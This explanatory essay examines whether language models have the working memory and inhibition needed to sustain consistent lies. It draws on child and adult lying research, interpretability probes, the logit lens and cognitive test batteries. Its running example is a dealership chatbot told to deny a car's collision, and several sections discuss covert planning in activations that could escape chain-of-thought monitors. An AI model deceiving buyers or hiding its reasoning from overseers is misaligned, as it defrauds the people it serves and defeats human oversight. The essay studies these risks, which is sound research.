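# Working memory and inhibition in language models, and what consistent deception needs of them

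## What keeping up a lie requires, and which parts of a language model might supply it

Working memory is the ability to hold a small amount of information and use or change it while doing something else. Inhibition is the ability to hold back a response that comes readily, such as the true answer to a question. Psychologists count both among the executive functions, the abilities people use to steer their thought and behaviour towards a goal, and many think that lying draws on both. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also produce false statements and stand by them over several questions. Because they have no brain, anything that serves as memory or self-control in them must be in the text they can read, the reasoning they write out before they answer, or the numbers they compute to produce each word. Its location affects how long a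 model could keep up a deception and where an overseer would have to look to catch one.

Suppose a dealership uses a language model to sell second-hand cars by chat. In written instructions that buyers cannot see, the dealer has told the model that a blue hatchback was in a collision two years ago, that a workshop replaced and repainted its left front door, and that an insurer paid the claim. The model's task is to sell the car this week at full price. A buyer asks whether the car has ever been in an accident, and the model answers that it has not. The buyer remarks that the left front door looks a slightly different blue from the rest. The model replies that a previous owner resprayed it after a scratch in a car park. Ten questions later, after discussing tyres and finance, the buyer asks whether the insurer will have anything about the car on file.

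An honest yes would contradict the first answer. A no might be believed, unless the buyer can look up the record. The model could also say that the insurer paid for the scratch. That fits the story so far, but a new claim that the paint faded in the sun would not.

To keep up the lie in such a conversation, the model must do four things. It must keep track of the truth about the accident, because otherwise it can't tell which questions might expose the lie. It must keep track of what it has said, and to whom, so that its story about the scratch in the car park is the same ten questions later. It must remember the plan, which is to sell the car and deny the accident while answering honestly about the mileage, where the truth doesn't hurt the sale. And it must block the true answer whenever a question brings it to mind. In a person, inhibition would block the true answer and working memory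 would do the rest.

Psychologists have drawn up a similar list for people. In *Lying Takes Time*, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues write that a liar often has to make up a story instead of recalling one, must avoid contradicting herself or anything the listener already knows, and has to keep the truth active in memory without letting it slip out. They tie these demands to working memory, inhibition and task switching, which here means moving between honest and false answers. For the car seller, switching is part of the plan, which has to specify the few subjects that call for a lie.

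### Evidence from children and adults

Experiments show that children who lie can contradict themselves when asked follow-up questions. Talwar and Lee (2008), in *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children’s Lying Behavior*, told children aged three to eight not to peek at a toy. Most peeked and later denied it, and what they said afterwards was not always consistent with the denial.

*It takes one to know one* (Yeter, Kooi and colleagues) describes an earlier experiment by Talwar and Lee in which a simple question exposed children's lies. The experimenter showed a child a toy, asked the child to guess the next one, and left the room after telling the child not to look. Most children looked. Many then denied it, but when the experimenter asked them to guess the toy, those under five often named it correctly. Psychologists call this semantic leakage: the liar reveals something that an honest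 person could not have known. Children get better at controlling it between about six and eight, when they also begin to fit their lies to what the listener believes. *Lying in the Elementary School Years* (Talwar, Gordon and Lee, 2007) reports a version with 172 children aged six to eleven that used the answer to a trivia question instead of a toy. Half of the children peeked. Children who better understood what one person believes about another person's beliefs also tended to be better at keeping up a denial over a series of questions.

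Leakage can also help listeners detect a lie. Yeter and colleagues told 128 children between four and fourteen a story in which a mother finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her two sons who put something there. One son denies putting anything in the bed, while the other denies putting an apple in it, though his mother never mentioned an apple. The children used this slip to identify the culprit 73% of the time. The car seller runs the same risk. If the buyer has mentioned only an odd shade of blue, a reply about the replacement door reveals the repair even if the seller never mentions a collision.

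It is less clear how much of this depends on executive function, because the correlations are small. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (2021) pooled 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged two to nineteen. Across 94 estimates, executive function correlated with lying at .13, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences in lying between children. Theory of mind, the understanding that other people's beliefs can differ from one's own, correlated slightly more strongly, at .17. In the same data, executive function correlated more strongly with keeping up a lie than with telling it in the first place, and this difference matters more for a long conversation than the overall correlations do.

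Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 Chinese children, just under four years old at the start, and tested them three times about four months apart. Each child hid a sticker in one of two cups and could keep it by pointing the experimenter to the wrong one. The children did so on an average of 4.6 of ten trials at the first test and 8.4 at the last. Working memory, measured by having children repeat strings of digits, did not predict whose lying would increase. Inhibition predicted it weakly (p = .063, short of the usual .05 threshold). But a child who points at the wrong cup has no story to defend afterward, so the game may have required little working memory.

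Researchers studying adults have often measured response time. Participants answer questions on a computer as fast as possible, some truthfully and some falsely, and the experimenter subtracts the average time for truthful answers from the average time for lies. In *When deception becomes easy*, truthful answers took an average of 1,410 milliseconds and lies 1,577. Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants and found that lies were slower by 1.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.17), a large effect, even after correcting for publication bias. The size of the effect varied greatly between studies.

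Lying also seems to slow people's answers only in laboratory experiments. Two earlier meta-analyses of interview studies found differences of 0.02 and 0.13, neither statistically significant. Suchotzki and colleagues attributed this to poor measurement, because the interviewers often used stopwatches, timed only a few answers per person, and didn't tell the liars to hurry. Another possibility is that ordinary conversation gives liars enough time to do the extra mental work without a measurable delay.

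Lies take longer than truths partly because people have to construct them, so the extra time alone does not show that people are suppressing the truth. Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, asked participants to name the colour of a square or lie about it, and the delay grew when there were two or three possible lies to choose from instead of one. *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception* offers more direct evidence for inhibition. The gap in response time between lies and truths normally widens as answers get slower, and successful suppression should prevent this. In two experiments, the gap stopped widening only among participants with better inhibitory skills. However, the researchers had identified those participants by the small gap between their lies and truths, which makes the argument somewhat circular.

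If lying fills up working memory, a second task done at the same time should slow lies more than truths. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018), a meta-analysis of studies that tried this, found instead that the extra load slightly narrowed the gap in response time between lies and truths (a standardised difference of −0.18), because truthful answers became slower. Apparently, telling the truth quickly also takes some spare capacity.

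### The parts of a language model

Lying seems to take people more time and effort than telling the truth. A language model does about the same amount of calculation for a true word as for a false one, so its limits have to show up in something other than the amount of calculation per word.

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and they do not change during a conversation. The weights hold general knowledge, such as the capital of Australia, but they do not hold the hatchback's collision, which the model has only because the dealer wrote it down.

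The context window is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token. In the example, this is the dealer's instructions, the buyer's questions and the model's own earlier replies. The text stays there word for word until the conversation outgrows the window or the chat software cuts some of it, so the model can still read the sentence about the scratch ten questions later.

To produce a token the model makes one forward pass, which is a run through a stack of layers from bottom to top. At each token's position there is a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, and every layer *l* updates it by adding two things:

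*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

Here *a* is the output of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and *m* is the output of a small network that processes each position separately. After the top layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a matrix *U* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the next pass begins. The intermediate numbers that a pass computes are called activations.

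The software keeps some activations after each pass and discards the rest. For each token, it stores two lists of numbers at every layer, called a key and a value, in the key-value cache. The key determines how much attention a later token gives to the earlier one, and the value is the information the later token receives. Suppose that, while processing the buyer's remark about the paint, the model computes at some middle layer that the remark threatens its story. The model could use that result from the cache when processing later tokens, even though it never wrote the result down.

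The cache contains nothing that the text and the weights do not already determine. It also passes results only upward through the layers. If a result first appears at layer 20 of an earlier token, a later token can use it only from layer 21 upward, so a long series of inferences eventually runs out of layers. To make a result available to lower layers, the model has to write it out as a token and read it again.

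Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out in tokens before its answer, makes use of this. The car seller might write that the buyer has noticed the door, that a scratch would explain it, and that the reply should leave out the workshop. These sentences are in the context window like any other text while the model writes its reply. The buyer usually cannot see them, but the company that runs the model often can. Many chat systems discard them when the turn ends, so the model may have to work out its plan again.

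| Part | What it holds for the car seller | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | General knowledge about cars, paint and insurance | Until someone trains the model further |
| Context window | The instructions and the conversation so far | Until the text outgrows the window or the software cuts it |
| Activations | Intermediate results for the current token | One forward pass, apart from what goes into the cache |
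| Key-value cache | Results computed at earlier tokens | As long as the software keeps it; the text can restore it |
| Chain of thought | Written reasoning about what to admit and what to deny | At least until the reply is complete, often no longer |

The context window does much of the four jobs. It holds the truth, the record of what has been said, and as much of the plan as the dealer spelled out. But working memory also involves using information, so the line about the collision helps the seller only if attention retrieves it at the right moment. The parts of the plan that the dealer left open, such as how bad the scratch was supposed to be, have no fixed location. They may be in the chain of thought or in the cache, or the model may make them up anew at each turn. No component is specifically assigned to block the true answer. By whatever mechanism, the model has to end up giving "no"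 a higher probability than "yes", although the instructions a few hundred tokens earlier support "yes".

### Telling a lie from an error

The car seller's denial could also be a mistake, since a model with forty cars in its instructions might mix up two hatchbacks. A false statement counts as a lie if it both contradicts what tests show the model represents as true and serves an instruction or aim. Otherwise it is an error, which researchers often call a hallucination when the model has made up something plausible.

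Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, turn the distinction into a measurement. They take questions with known answers and add up the probability that the model gives to all the correct ones. They then define:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

The "lying intent" is an instruction that either tells the model to lie or gives it a reason to, such as an order to sell a product at any cost. If a model rarely errs when asked plainly and nearly always errs under such an instruction, ignorance cannot explain the difference. For one experiment, the researchers chose questions on which the model's error rate was below 0.1 when asked plainly and above 0.9 under the instruction. This measure applies to a set of questions and cannot classify a single answer, because some of the false answers under a lying instruction will be ordinary mistakes.

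In 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues proposed a test for whether a model is lying in an individual case. They distinguish a model's stated belief, which is its answer to a direct question, from its accepted belief, which shows in how its behaviour changes when the facts in front of it change. The tester alters the context and asks the question again. If the answer follows the context, the model is honest. If the answer changes each time to contradict the context, the model must be using the true information to produce the false answer, and it is lying. They had trained GPT-3.5 with a judge that rewarded wrong answers about fruit. The model answered that apples were high in potassium when the text described them as low in it, and that they were low when the text described them as high.

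This fails for the car seller because the model gives the same denial of an accident whether or not the collision is in its instructions, although the denial is truthful only when the collision is left out. Hofstätter and colleagues class such cases as unidentifiable from behaviour. They fall back on revealed belief, where they put the model in a situation in which it does better by acting on the truth, and infer its belief from what it does. For example, the dealership's mechanic could ask the car seller what to check before handing over the hatchback. If the model suggests the hinges and alignment of the left front door, information about the collision is available to it.

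Revealed beliefs can also be inconsistent. After insisting that bananas were green, GPT-3.5 passed over a banana when asked to pick something yellow for a child to paint, but then chose one to add yellow to a still life. The models of 2023 are out of date, but the method still has this problem, because a model's behaviour in one scenario may not show what it represented in another. Evidence from inside the model at the moment of the denial avoids the need to infer from one scenario to another.

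### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For the car seller, they would write several hundred sales conversations, half of them about cars with a collision in the instructions, and run the model on each. They would record the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer just before the answer about accidents. Then they would fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

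σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

comes out near 1 for the damaged cars and near 0 for the others, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The test comes on conversations that played no part in the fitting. If the probe still separates the damaged cars from the undamaged ones while the model answers "no" about all of them, its activations carry the truth at the moment of the denial. This is the very case that the changed context could not decide.

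A probe might succeed only because it responds to the word "collision" in the instructions, so a careful tester would include instructions that mention a collision involving a different car. Even if a probe finds information, the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and see whether the answer changes, as Huan and colleagues did when they searched for the circuits involved in lying.

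Huan and colleagues also built a measure similar to the probe. They ran a model on 200 pairs of prompts, each pairing a prompt that called for a lie with one that called for an honest answer, and used the differences in hidden states to extract a direction associated with lying. Each token is then scored by how far its hidden state points in that direction. The score tracks the act of lying, whereas the imagined car probe tracks the fact behind the lie, and a model could in principle show either signal without the other.

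The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies the hidden state from an intermediate layer by *U*, as if that layer were the last, to rank the possible next tokens. Huan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to lie about the capital of Australia, and then applied the logit lens. At the formatting markers that chat software inserts between the question and the reply, the lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the middle and late layers, before the model had produced any of its answer.

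The lens can show only what lines up with single tokens in the vocabulary, so it might miss a plan to blame the paint on a scratch. Middle layers also aren't trained to produce hidden states that make sense when multiplied by *U*, so an unreadable result is weak evidence that nothing is there. For the car seller's denial, the lens might show "yes" ranked first halfway up and "no" ranked first near the top, which would look much like a person holding back the truth. But it might also show "no" ranked first from the first readable layer. The lens alone then could not show whether the model had blocked the true answer in some form that the lens misses or had never retrieved it.

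## Three views of whether the comparison with human memory and self-control holds

Researchers disagree about what counts as working memory in a language model. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares memory in people and machines, uses the term for the context window and, at a lower level, for the key-value cache. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reserves it for mechanisms that actively select and change what they hold, and treats the ordinary context window as a passive buffer that the model can read but not edit. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough.

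Which view is right affects where an overseer should look for lies. On what might be called the written-reasoning view, models have only weak versions of working memory and inhibition, so they must work out any difficult lie in text that someone could read. On the hidden-reasoning view, activations or weights can do this work, and the reasoning behind a lie may leave no written trace. On the transcript view, the comparison with people fails because a model can reread the exact words of a lie it has already told, but may have nowhere to keep a plan it never wrote down.

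The views assign the car seller's four jobs differently:

| Job | Written-reasoning view | Hidden-reasoning view | Transcript view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the truth | The instructions hold it; the chain of thought applies it to hard questions | Activations bring it forward from the instructions | The instructions hold it and the model rereads them |
| Keep track of what it has said, and to whom | The chain of thought checks a new answer against old ones | Activations pick out the earlier answers that matter | The transcript holds it exactly, but only for this buyer |
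| Remember the plan | The chain of thought | Activations, or weights if someone trained the model to lie | Perhaps nothing does, and the model plans again at each turn |
| Block the true answer | A weak ability that often fails | Activations, before the first word of the reply | Perhaps nothing needs to, because the instructions already favour "no" |

Few researchers defend any of these views outright. Most of the relevant papers report experiments on memory or reasoning, not lying, so conclusions about lying are often inferences from their results.

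### Working out the lie in writing

The buyer's first question, about accidents, is easy to lie about because the model needs only one fact from its instructions and the order to deny it. The question about the insurer takes more steps. The model has to find the claim in its instructions, notice that the buyer might be able to look it up, recall that it has blamed a scratch, judge whether an insurer would have paid for a scratch, and choose between denying the claim and explaining it. Each step depends on the one before, so a single forward pass may not have enough layers to complete them all. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on how many calculations several models can do in sequence in one pass.

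Suppose the buyer then finds a label on the left front door showing that the door was made several years after the car. A resprayed scratch does not explain a newer door. The model needs a harmless reason for replacing the door that is consistent with anything it has said about the scratch, the previous owner and the insurer. On the written-reasoning view, a model that finds such a reason has almost certainly compared several possibilities in its chain of thought first. That text would mention the collision and the reason for hiding it, so anyone who read it would discover the lie.

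An overseer can catch deception by reading a model's reasoning only if the model writes it candidly, and weak inhibition makes that more likely. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI describes this lack of control as reassuring for safety. If a model cannot keep a subject out of its reasoning when told to, it will have trouble making its plan for a denial look innocent. A model with weak memory would have to write its plan down, and if its self-control were also weak, it could not disguise what it wrote.

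Korbak and colleagues and OpenAI both claim less than this. Korbak and colleagues' argument is about hard tasks in general. They think harms that require planning ahead and avoiding detection will likely need written reasoning, but they accept that the incriminating part could stay in the activations while the written part looks harmless. OpenAI's statement is about control over the chain of thought, and applying it to inhibition in the psychologists' sense is an inference. A model that is bad at keeping a subject out of its reasoning could still be very good at keeping it out of its answers. The inference is therefore doubtful for the car seller, which can mention the collision freely in its private reasoning as long as its reply to the buyer denies it.

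The view also leaves out easy lies. If a buyer accepts the model's first "no" when asking whether a car is damaged, the model never has to keep up a detailed story, but the buyer still pays full price for a damaged car. Huan and colleagues found that models lied better as they grew larger and better at reasoning. This trend is consistent with hard lies depending on written reasoning, but it does not favour one view over the other, because larger models can also do more in their activations.

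### Carrying the load in activations or weights

The best evidence for hidden reasoning comes from an improved version of the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude, the model family made by their employer, Anthropic. At each layer *l* they measured how a small change in the hidden state would change the top layer's hidden state at the same position *t* and at later positions *t*′, then averaged over a thousand prompts:

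*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(top, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

The result is a matrix that translates a middle layer's hidden state into the form that the top layer uses. Multiplying by *U* then ranks the words in the vocabulary as before:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J*(*l*) · *h*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. If *J* changed nothing, this would be the logit lens. The averaging is important because it removes whatever is specific to one prompt. The result is a list of words that the hidden state would tend to make the model say at some point, given the occasion. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that these words describe.

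In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the results as neuroscientists. They helped develop the theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. In one experiment they describe, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence. The lens showed 9 and then 7, although neither number belonged in the sentence. This closely fits the definition of working memory.

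Other experiments show that the model uses what the lens finds. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, it said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued writing in Spanish. The J-space therefore seems to contribute more to deliberate answers than to routine ones, and deciding how to answer the buyer would be deliberate.

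The J-space can also contain plans that the model does not express. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" there when the model's output stated no such strategy. In a model trained to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". Dehaene and Naccache take such findings as clear signs that the model can deliberate covertly.

How much a model can hold in mind is less certain. The first estimate was about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items for human working memory, but many of the 25 were facets of the same thing. A later analysis found only one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. Holding a concept in mind also made the model moderately worse at arithmetic, similar to the way people do worse when they take on a second task. Six ideas would be enough for the accident, the door, the scratch, the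 insurer and the intention to deny, so the car seller might manage the question about the insurer without writing anything down. But the estimate of six did not come from a test of lying, and it is unclear how many inferences a model can make among those ideas before it replies.

The evidence is direct for very short lies. When Huan and colleagues switched off the small networks in roughly the first fifteen layers at the formatting markers, where the logit lens had shown possible lies, the model often told the truth instead. The markers are the same in every conversation, so a person reading them learns nothing about the lie. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) similarly found that many leading models did better on artificial problems when given meaningless filler to process before answering. They do not claim that this would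 evade a monitor in a realistic case of misconduct.

Part of the deception could also be stored in the model's weights. The dealer could train the model on thousands of conversations in which a seller denies accidents, much as Hofstätter and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to give wrong answers about fruit. The model would then deny accidents out of habit, without planning. It would still have to represent the collision somewhere, though, because otherwise the denial would be an error rather than deception.

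None of these experiments tests whether a model can keep up a false story over many questions. Huan and colleagues had a sales agent talk to a simulated buyer for three rounds, but they scored its honesty and its sales, not whether its story stayed the same. The strongest statements about deception are warnings. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the ability to reason without visible text a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that developers could not easily catch dangerous planning if models could reason extensively without a chain of thought (CoT). This conditional claim does not assert that any model already plans long deceptions this way.

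Someone with access to a model's activations may still be able to detect a plan that the model hasn't written down. The J-space experiments depend on that access. If the dealership rented its car-selling model from Anthropic, the dealership's managers could examine only the model's text, while Anthropic could also examine its activations.

It is also uncertain how long such a plan lasts. Dehaene and Naccache point out that loops of activity sustain information in the brain, whereas a language model only reacts to its input, one forward pass at a time. They add that each new token goes back into the model, which gives it a kind of loop while it produces text. That loop stops when the car seller finishes its reply, and the buyer might not write again until the next day.

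### Rereading the lie

By the tenth question, a human salesman might be unsure whether he blamed the scratch on a car park or a narrow garage. The model can reread what it said, and that sentence is no harder to store after a day than after a minute. So the model largely avoids the human burden of remembering a lie, as long as the conversation fits in its context window.

The transcript also reduces how much the model has to plan. Once the model has written that a previous owner resprayed the door, its later answers only have to fit that story. The written lie in effect serves as notes, so the model needs no private reasoning to keep track of the story. The lie looks innocent to anyone who has not seen the dealer's instructions.

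Storing the earlier answers does not guarantee that the model will use them correctly. *AI Meets Brain* notes that models, like people, recall material at some positions in a long text better than at others. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested consistency with a version of Twenty Questions. They told a model to think of an object without naming it, then asked up to 250 questions about whether the object was heavier, longer or harder than other objects. A person who has a bicycle in mind can compare each new object with a bicycle, but a model with no object in mind has to find an answer that fits all the earlier ones, which gets harder as they accumulate.

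GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and never reached the end of a game. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have no lasting private state and make up their answers as they go. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, length and so on, it still finished only 27.5% of its games. So the lack of a private object cannot explain most of the failures. Many must come from mistakes in comparing things or reading the text. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

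The car seller has one advantage over the players in this game, because its instructions state the truth about the accident. It has no such advantage for the parts of its story that it invents. If it has said that the scratch was small and that a friend of the previous owner repaired it for very little money, it cannot easily say later that the insurer paid.

Lying may nevertheless demand less private memory than such games do. In Hangman, the host must choose a word before the first guess. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot guarantee both that the word stays undetermined and that its answers stay true to one word. The car seller doesn't need to decide which car park the scratch happened in until the buyer asks, because no earlier answer depends on it. Once the seller has answered, the detail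 is in the transcript.

A liar without private memory loses foresight. An experienced salesman who expects a question about insurance might admit to a minor insured repair at the start, because that story would hold up if someone checked the records. A model could reach the same idea in its chain of thought, but once the chat system had discarded that reasoning, the model would still have the text of its story but not its reason for choosing it.

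The model could work out the plan again from the same instructions, and it will probably reach the same plan if they leave only one sensible course. If several plans would work, it may choose a different one. At the second question it might decide to admit to a small repair if the buyer presses, and at the tenth it might deny that any workshop ever worked on the car. A supporter of the hidden-reasoning view can reply that the activations would lead the model back to its plan each time, but this is true only if the remaining text is enough to determine the plan.

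The model also has to keep track of whom it has told what. Suppose a husband and wife write to the dealership separately about the hatchback. The model tells her that the scratch happened in a car park and tells him that a stone hit the door. Each conversation is internally consistent, but the couple will notice the difference when they compare answers. A human salesman would find it hard to keep the two accounts consistent, and the model cannot do it at all unless the dealership's software shows it one conversation during the other or its instructions already specify the story.

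Inhibition also looks different on the transcript view. A salesman who saw the wrecked car remembers it when someone asks about accidents, and he has to hold that memory back. For the model, the collision appears in the same instructions that tell it to deny the accident, so "no" may be its most likely answer from the start, with nothing to hold back. But developers train chat models to be honest, and that training may make "yes" more likely whatever the dealer has written.

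These applications to lying are inferences. Huang and colleagues and Baldelli and colleagues argue that models lack a private working memory and would be more reliable with one. When Huang and colleagues mention deception, they mean that a model can claim to have thought of a number when it has not. Neither group studied lies told to achieve an aim or presented the transcript as an advantage for liars.

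### Five questions on which the views part

Each of the three views can be right about different lies. The car seller might produce its first denial entirely in its activations, keep to the scratch story by rereading it, and need written reasoning only when the buyer finds the label on the door. But the views differ on what would break its story. The written-reasoning view predicts that if the dealer turned off written reasoning, the story would fail as the questions got harder, while the hidden-reasoning view predicts that it would often hold. The transcript view predicts that deleting the early part of the conversation would lead to contradictions even in a model that reasons well.

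The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. How strong are working memory and inhibition in language models? The written-reasoning view needs both to be weak when the model cannot write. Tests designed for people can help to settle this, provided that the model cannot pass a memory test by rereading the answer in its context window.

2. Does private state exist? If a model can carry an unwritten choice from one turn to the next, it can hold a plan that no reader of its text will find. If it cannot, any plan that lasts must be in the text or the weights, or the model must be able to work it out again from them.

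3. Does lying suppress a truth that the model has already computed? The comparison with human inhibition requires that the true answer first becomes available and that something then overrides it. A model that moved directly from the instruction to the denial would produce the same words without any inhibition.

4. Do secrets and personas last? A persona is a character that the model has instructions or training to play, such as a cheerful salesman with nothing to hide. The transcript should help a model stay in character, but a long conversation also adds text that competes with the original instructions.

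5. Do lies need legible reasoning? This combines two issues, since a model might need to write in order to lie well and yet write something that a monitor cannot interpret. The written-reasoning view gives the overseer a reliable way to catch hard lies only if the model has to write and the monitor can understand what it writes.

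## How models perform on psychological tests of memory and inhibition

Most psychological tests of working memory and inhibition are short, artificial tasks unrelated to lying. A person might repeat a string of digits backwards, or name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Researchers have rewritten many of these tasks as text for language models, so that models' scores can be compared with people's. The scores are evidence about how strong the two abilities are in models, and especially about the claim that both are weak when a model cannot write out its reasoning.

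Most of the results come from two studies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave seven tests to six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and worded each test in thirty ways. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen tests to 54 models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, and compared their answers with published human data, mostly the records of individual participants.

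### Repeating, reversing and updating

In the forward digit span test, a person hears or sees digits such as 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 7 and repeats them in order. In the backward version, the person repeats them in reverse, as 7, 9, 1, 8, 2, 5. People manage about seven digits forwards and five backwards. The backward version is a fuller test of working memory because the person has to reorder the digits as well as remember them.

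Two other tests interrupt the memorising with a second task. In operation span, the participant checks a sum such as (5 × 2) + 1 = 8, gets an item to remember, then checks another sum, and so on, recalling all the items at the end. Reading span replaces the sums with sentences, and the participant judges whether each one makes sense.

In the *n*-back test, letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. In a 2-back test with the letters G, V, G, the third letter is a match. The comparison moves along by one with each new letter, so the participant must constantly update the letters they hold in memory.

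De Langis and colleagues set the six models' accuracy beside rough estimates for people:

| Test | Lowest to highest model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Forward span, 50 digits | .99–1.00 | .00 |
| Backward span, 15 digits | .00–.83 | .00 |
| Operation span | .92–.99 | .53 |
| Reading span | .66–.98 | .48 |
| 1-back | .76–.99 | .98 |
| 2-back | .68–.89 | .91 |
| 3-back | .67–.85 | .75 |

The models far outperform people at repeating information, but their lead shrinks or disappears when they have to rearrange or update it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B both reliably repeated fifty digits. When asked to reverse fifteen digits, Llama-3.1-70B was correct 83% of the time, while Qwen2-7B never was.

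In all of these tests, the material stays in the model's context window. A person hears each digit once and must keep it in mind, but a model can copy the digits from its context, so forward digit span measures how well it copies text. Hou and colleagues therefore warn that their digit span scores do not estimate memory capacity. Low scores are more informative than high ones. In a 2-back test, the letter in question is still in the context, two places back, so a model that gets it wrong has either failed to pick out the right letter or misunderstood the task, rather than forgotten the letter.

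The errors that Hou and colleagues counted suggest that this happens often. In the 2-back test, models declared a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. Models also accepted real matches only 5 percentage points more often than lures, which are letters that had appeared recently but in the wrong place. For people, the gap was 37 points. Earlier, Gong and Zhang noted in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* that accuracy on *n*-back tests falls as *n* grows, and they suspected that the attention mechanism was the cause. But Hou and colleagues also cite Hu and Lewis, who traced some failures to models not understanding the instructions.

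The two studies disagree about whether models beat people at operation span. In Hou and colleagues' data, the models recalled 58% of the letters and people recalled 76%. Their panel includes many very small models, and the gap disappeared among the models that got at least half right on three-letter lists. The 54 models also averaged only 61% correct at reversing three digits, compared with 96% for people. Whether language models appear to have a larger working memory than humans therefore depends on which models and human results one compares.

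### Card sorting

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well a person can find a rule from feedback and drop it when it stops working. The participant might see a card with two red triangles and have to match it to one of four others: one red circle, two green stars, three yellow crosses or four blue triangles. The circle is correct if the hidden rule is colour, the stars if it is number, and the blue triangles if it is shape. The experimenter says only "right" or "wrong", and changes the rule without warning after ten to fifteen cards.

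Healthy adults sort about 77% of cards correctly. With instructions close to the human ones, the six language models in de Langis and colleagues' study scored between 12% and 32%. Picking one of the three rules at random for each card would give about 33%. Some prompts also told the models to keep a rule after "right" and change it after "wrong". A player who followed this strategy would make only a few mistakes each time the correct rule changed, but the best model reached only 52%. All six got worse as the conversation went on.

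These failures may have little to do with inhibition. A participant who keeps sorting by colour after the rule has changed to shape makes a perseverative error, a sign of difficulty suppressing an old habit. In the published study, such errors made up less than 10% of the models' answers under the basic instructions, while other errors made up 60% or more. The models mostly hadn't learned a rule in the first place, so they had no old rule to suppress. An earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), reported perseverative errors in 31% to 50% of answers from the same six models. The kind of error evidently varied more between the two versions than the low scores did.

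### Ignoring a competing answer

In the flanker test, participants see a string of letters and press one key if the middle letter is X or C and another if it is B or V. The string is congruent if the surrounding letters, or flankers, match the same key as the middle letter, as in XXCXX, and incongruent if they match the other key, as in BBCBB.

People answer 93% to 96% of incongruent strings correctly, though more slowly than congruent ones. The models that de Langis and colleagues tested got 40% to 60% of the incongruent strings right and did far better on the congruent ones. A model that always followed the flankers would get every incongruent string wrong, so the models must have picked out the middle letter some of the time. Even when they answered correctly, they gave the right answer a lower probability if the flankers conflicted with it.

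That may be a sign of weak inhibition, or the models may have had trouble finding the middle of a string, a possibility De Langis and colleagues raised in the 2025 version. One model's written reasoning in the later study gives this second explanation some support, because it included the possibility that the middle letter was the third one, although the strings had up to eleven letters. Hou and colleagues used arrows instead of letters and found no reliable difference between people and the full set of 54 models. Conflict raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people. But only 18 of the models did reliably better than chance when all the arrows pointed the same way. In those 18, conflict raised the error rate by 32 percentage points more than it did in people.

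In the Stroop test, a person sees the word RED in blue ink and has to say "blue". Skilled readers read words without trying to, so "red" comes to mind first and they have to hold it back. A text version has to describe the ink. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), for example, tells the model that the word 'RED' is in red ink on a congruent item and in another colour on an incongruent one, and asks for the ink colour both times.

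Hou and colleagues found a much larger Stroop effect in models than in people. The models' accuracy fell from .926 on congruent items to .555 on incongruent ones, while people's fell from .976 to .925. On incongruent items, the models answered with the word itself 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Most of the models' mistakes were therefore the kind expected from failing to suppress the word, and models in every family made more of these mistakes than people did.

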